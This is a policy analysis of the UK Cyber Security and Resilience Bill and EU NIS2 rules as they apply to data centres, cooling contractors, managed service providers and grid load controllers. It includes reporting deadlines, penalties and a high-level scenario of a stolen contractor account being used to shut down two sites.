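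Under the Bill, operators will have to send Ofcom and the NCSC a first notice within 24 hours of becoming aware of a reportable incident and a full report within 72 hours. They must then tell the customers the incident has probably affected. The current regulations require reports only when an incident has significantly disrupted a service. The Bill also covers incidents that "could have had" a significant impact, so operators might have to report an intruder who explored the cooling controls for months without changing anything. Volt Typhoon's known intrusions into American utilities were of this kind.

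Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, a law-firm briefing, gives the maximum penalties. Serious failures, such as security or notification breaches, can cost a company £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The percentage will set the limit for companies with turnover above £425 million, including the biggest cloud companies. Lesser failures can cost £10 million or 2 per cent.

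### Suppliers with access to many clients

A managed service provider looks after other organisations' computer systems, usually through a standing connection. When introducing the Bill in the Lords, the government said these providers' deep access to customers' systems makes them an increasingly attractive way in for attackers, according to the debate transcript published by Westminster Brief. Under the Bill, the Information Commission, which also enforces data protection law, would regulate medium and large providers. These providers would have their own security duties and the same reporting deadlines as data centres.

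It is unclear whether a cooling contractor would fall into this category. The government's examples are IT helpdesks and cyber security services. A company that runs a customer's BMS remotely could reasonably be said to manage a computer system, and the government's explanation of network and information systems includes control systems. The case is much weaker for a company that repairs compressors and occasionally logs in to read a fault code. Small contractors would be outside the category whatever work they do.

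Regulators could still reach such a company by designating it a critical supplier. According to the law-firm briefing, specialist cooling and power firms might be candidates. But a regulator must first notice that a supplier is critical, and Ofcom does not yet have a register of data centres, let alone of the contractors they share. Ofcom could sensibly ask about remote connections when operators register.

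Some MPs wanted to limit concentration by capping the number of customers each managed service provider could serve, as proposed in an amendment reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting)* (2026). A cap would limit how many sites an attacker could access with one stolen account, but it could also push operators towards contractors with less experience and weaker security.

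### Switching demand from a distance

The Bill's other new category is the large load controller, a company that can remotely change how much electricity other people's equipment uses. Car chargers, heat pumps and batteries connect over the internet to a central platform. When power is scarce or expensive, the platform sends signals that delay charging, turn down heating or make batteries discharge. A company that combines many devices this way is called an aggregator. It sells the combined change in demand to the grid operator or trades on price differences. Owners can usually set preferences or override the signals.

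Shifting demand away from the evening peak reduces the number of power stations and cables the country needs. Britain had 2.5 GW of this flexibility in 2023, and the government wants 10 to 12 GW by 2030, according to the energy department's consultation *Large Load Controllers* (DESNZ, 2026). But an intruder who controlled the platform could send a valid signal to every device at once, which would be a load-altering attack that didn't require hijacking appliances one by one.

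A company comes within scope if the devices it controls have a combined rating of at least 300 MW. About 43,000 home chargers of 7 kW each would reach that. The threshold understates the effect of batteries, which can change demand by up to twice their rating. The same rules apply to an intermediary that reaches 300 MW itself and has both the ability and the controller's permission to alter the signals. Smaller controllers that need a licence will have lighter cyber security conditions.

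The UK government's *Large load controllers* describes a hypothetical attack on a company that controls 500 MW of load. Malware disables the company's systems on a day when the grid is already under strain, and demand drops suddenly. If the connected generators were rated at 30 GW with an inertia constant of 4 seconds, frequency would initially rise by about 0.1 Hz per second, about 17 times as fast as it would after the same loss of demand on the Eastern Interconnection. The example assumes that disabling the systems would cut demand, but many devices could keep running on their last settings, as the Polish wind farms did when they lost communications. Sending false commands to the devices would therefore be more dangerous than disabling the systems.

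Manufacturers that only send firmware updates are outside the load control rules, although an update can change how every device that installs it behaves. DESNZ expects load controllers to manage this risk through their own supply chains, but this is a weak safeguard where the manufacturer is far larger than its customer.

AI data centres only partly fit the definition of a load controller. Batteries on a campus could count towards an aggregator's 300 MW threshold, but the official papers mention only chargers, heat pumps and batteries, not processors. A company that shifted 500 MW of computing between sites to suit the grid would probably not be a load controller, although it would have the same control over demand. DESNZ proposes to give large load controllers until the end of 2029 to meet its security standard in full.

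### European duties under NIS2

The British categories partly follow the EU's. Mondaq's *The UK Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* explains that Britain added data centres and managed service providers to mirror NIS2, the EU's second directive on network and information security. Member states had to apply NIS2 from October 2024. The directive covers medium-sized and large providers of data centre services, which it defines to include the facilities for power distribution and environmental control.

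NIS2 requires security measures that include access control, continuity plans, multi-factor authentication where appropriate and checks on direct suppliers. A 2024 implementing regulation sets much more detailed rules for data centres and managed service providers. They may allow connections from service providers only after a request for authorisation and only for a set period, such as the length of a maintenance job. This is close to the just-in-time access the NCSC recommends, and more specific than anything on this point in the British Bill.

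The EU also defines managed service providers more broadly than Britain does. Its definition includes companies that install, operate or maintain network and information systems, on site or remotely, so a contractor that maintains a BMS is more likely to be covered there. But NIS2 excludes data centres that companies own and run for their own use. An AI developer's private training campus might therefore fall outside the EU's data centre duties unless the developer belongs to another category, such as cloud computing. In Britain, the same campus would be covered at 10 MW or above.

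Companies must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. For a data centre, any complete loss of service counts as significant, as does a partial loss lasting more than an hour. National laws must set the maximum fine for the most important companies at no less than €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover.

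A separate EU regulation from 2024, the network code on cyber security for cross-border electricity flows, applies to companies whose compromise could disturb power exchanges between countries. Those that national authorities identify as high-impact or critical-impact must report a serious cyber attack within four hours of realising that it is reportable. The code covers electricity undertakings, a legal term that includes aggregators but excludes final customers. The four-hour deadline could therefore apply to a company that controls batteries across Europe, but a 500 MW data centre that only buys power would have no duties under the code.

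### Proposals to restrict suppliers

In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a new Cybersecurity Act that would let the EU identify high-risk suppliers from countries of concern and restrict their products in critical sectors. The European Parliament and national governments must agree to the proposal, which was apparently still under negotiation in early December. It therefore does not yet require any data centre to replace an inverter or a cooling controller.

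The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would set four levels of assurance for cloud services. In November the two MEPs leading the European Parliament's work on the proposal suggested extending these levels to private companies in critical sectors, according to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*. These companies would have to assess which of their critical activities rely on the cloud. A data centre whose chillers depend on a manufacturer's cloud platform might have to include that platform in its assessment.

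Britain is considering similar powers. *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience* (Woollacott, 2026) reported in August that ministers might use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to ban purchases from risky vendors. Lord Holmes, a member of the House of Lords quoted in Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, said a related scheme could require companies to submit technology contracts for security clearance before signing them.

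Like the American plan to keep out foreign adversaries' equipment, these restrictions would not stop a thief with a trusted contractor's password.

### One stolen account, two sites

Suppose a colocation company has its main EU office in Germany, with a 20 MW site near Frankfurt and another near London. At 2 a.m. on a Monday, someone uses a cooling contractor's stolen account to stop the chillers at both. By 2.30 the servers have shut down automatically and the company knows both sites are out of service.

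| Who | Britain in December 2026 | Britain under the Bill | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colocation operator | No duty under the NIS Regulations | Ofcom and the NCSC within 24 and 72 hours, then affected customers | German federal cyber security office within 24 and 72 hours, with a final report a month later |
| Cooling contractor | No duty | Information Commission and the NCSC within 24 and 72 hours, if it counts as a managed service provider | Authority where it has its main EU office, on the same timetable as the operator, if it is covered |
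| Maker of the chiller controllers | No duty | No duty unless a regulator has designated it a critical supplier | Within 24 and 72 hours, but only if attackers exploited a flaw in the product or breached the maker's own security |

Under both the Bill and NIS2, the operator would have to give a first notice by 2.30 a.m. on Tuesday and a fuller one by 2.30 a.m. on Thursday. It could not wait for proof of an attack, because the loss of service is itself reportable. The duty would apply to the British site wherever the company is based.

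The EU deadlines in the last row come from the Cyber Resilience Act, which has required manufacturers to report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe*. A stolen password is not a flaw in the controller, so the manufacturer would probably have nothing to report in this case.

The contractor's report would be the most useful, since only the contractor knows which other customers the stolen account could reach. If the contractor is too small for the law to cover, or does not count as a managed service provider, the operator's contract has to require the report. A clause requiring a phone call within an hour would also alert the operator much sooner than either law would.

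The authorities might take time to connect the two shutdowns. Ofcom and the German office would each receive a report about one failed site, and NIS2's arrangements for warning other member states do not include Britain. The operator could help by mentioning both sites in both reports.

Losing 40 MW would have little effect on either grid. If the sites were 500 MW campuses, reports filed by these deadlines would arrive too late to help a grid operator, as would the 72-hour reports that CISA has proposed. Neither the Bill nor NIS2 requires a data centre to call the grid operator first, so connection agreements would have to require it.

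### Cost, overlap and enforcement

The government estimates that the whole Bill will cost less than £150 million a year. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which checks the quality of such analysis, rated an early assessment fit for purpose in its *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (2025). That rating does not guarantee the estimate, and the government has since proposed 64 amendments that expanded the Bill. A company with eight racks would find it much harder than a large cloud provider to keep someone available for 24-hour reporting.

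In reply, the government estimates that data centre outages cost the industry billions of pounds a year. If the figure were £2 billion, preventing 7.5 per cent of those losses would cover the cost of the entire Bill, which mostly places duties on other sectors. Nobody knows whether the rules would prevent that much, especially as many outages come from ordinary faults.

A stronger complaint, raised by Microsoft, is that a cloud company running its own data centres could face two sets of duties for the same operation. Microsoft wants the Bill to exclude data centres that exist only to deliver another regulated service. This would reduce paperwork, but the Information Commission would then have to judge the security of switchgear and chillers, which is work even less familiar to it than to Ofcom.

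Lord Birt instead proposed a single regulator, the Office for Cyber Resilience. The government has resisted, arguing that sectors use different technology and need specialists who understand it. For data centres, that argument holds only if Ofcom hires people who understand industrial control systems. A shared reporting form could remove much of the duplication without merging regulators.

A related objection is that a duty to report near misses, meaning anything that "could have had" a serious effect, might send Ofcom too many trivial notices. UK Parliament amendment papers show that Baroness Neville-Jones proposed removing those words for data centres. But without them, an operator that found an intruder in its cooling controls might argue that no harm was likely and not report it. Ministers could solve most of this problem by carefully defining a significant impact in the later regulations.

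It is harder to say how well either system will work in practice. NCC Group, a security company, questions whether the Bill's requirements will "translate into measurable improvements", according to IT Pro's *Government slammed for ‘complacent’ cyber resilience stance*. NCC Group sells the services that companies would buy to comply, so it has no obvious interest in playing down the Bill. A government review in 2020 found that the existing regulations were raising standards, but unevenly between sectors. In the EU, the Commission formally warned 19 member states in May 2025 that they had not fully written NIS2 into national law.

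Large fines may also fail to address the weakest point, supplier access. Miller, in *Cyber security*, complains that most businesses check their suppliers once a year with a questionnaire. He runs a company that monitors AI agents, but the criticism is fair for remote access, because a form completed in January is little evidence of who still has a password in June. Ofcom could learn more during an inspection by asking an operator to list every open supplier connection and then close one.

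Britain can also put pressure on data centres without the Bill. Under the Data Centre Covenant, announced on 28 October 2026, sites that the government considers strategic can get help moving to the front of the queue for grid power if they pass five tests. Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026) reports that one test includes cyber standards above the legal baseline and sharing information with the NCSC. A developer facing years without a connection may care more about its place in the queue than about a possible fine. The government has not yet decided which sites count as strategic or published the baseline they would have to exceed.
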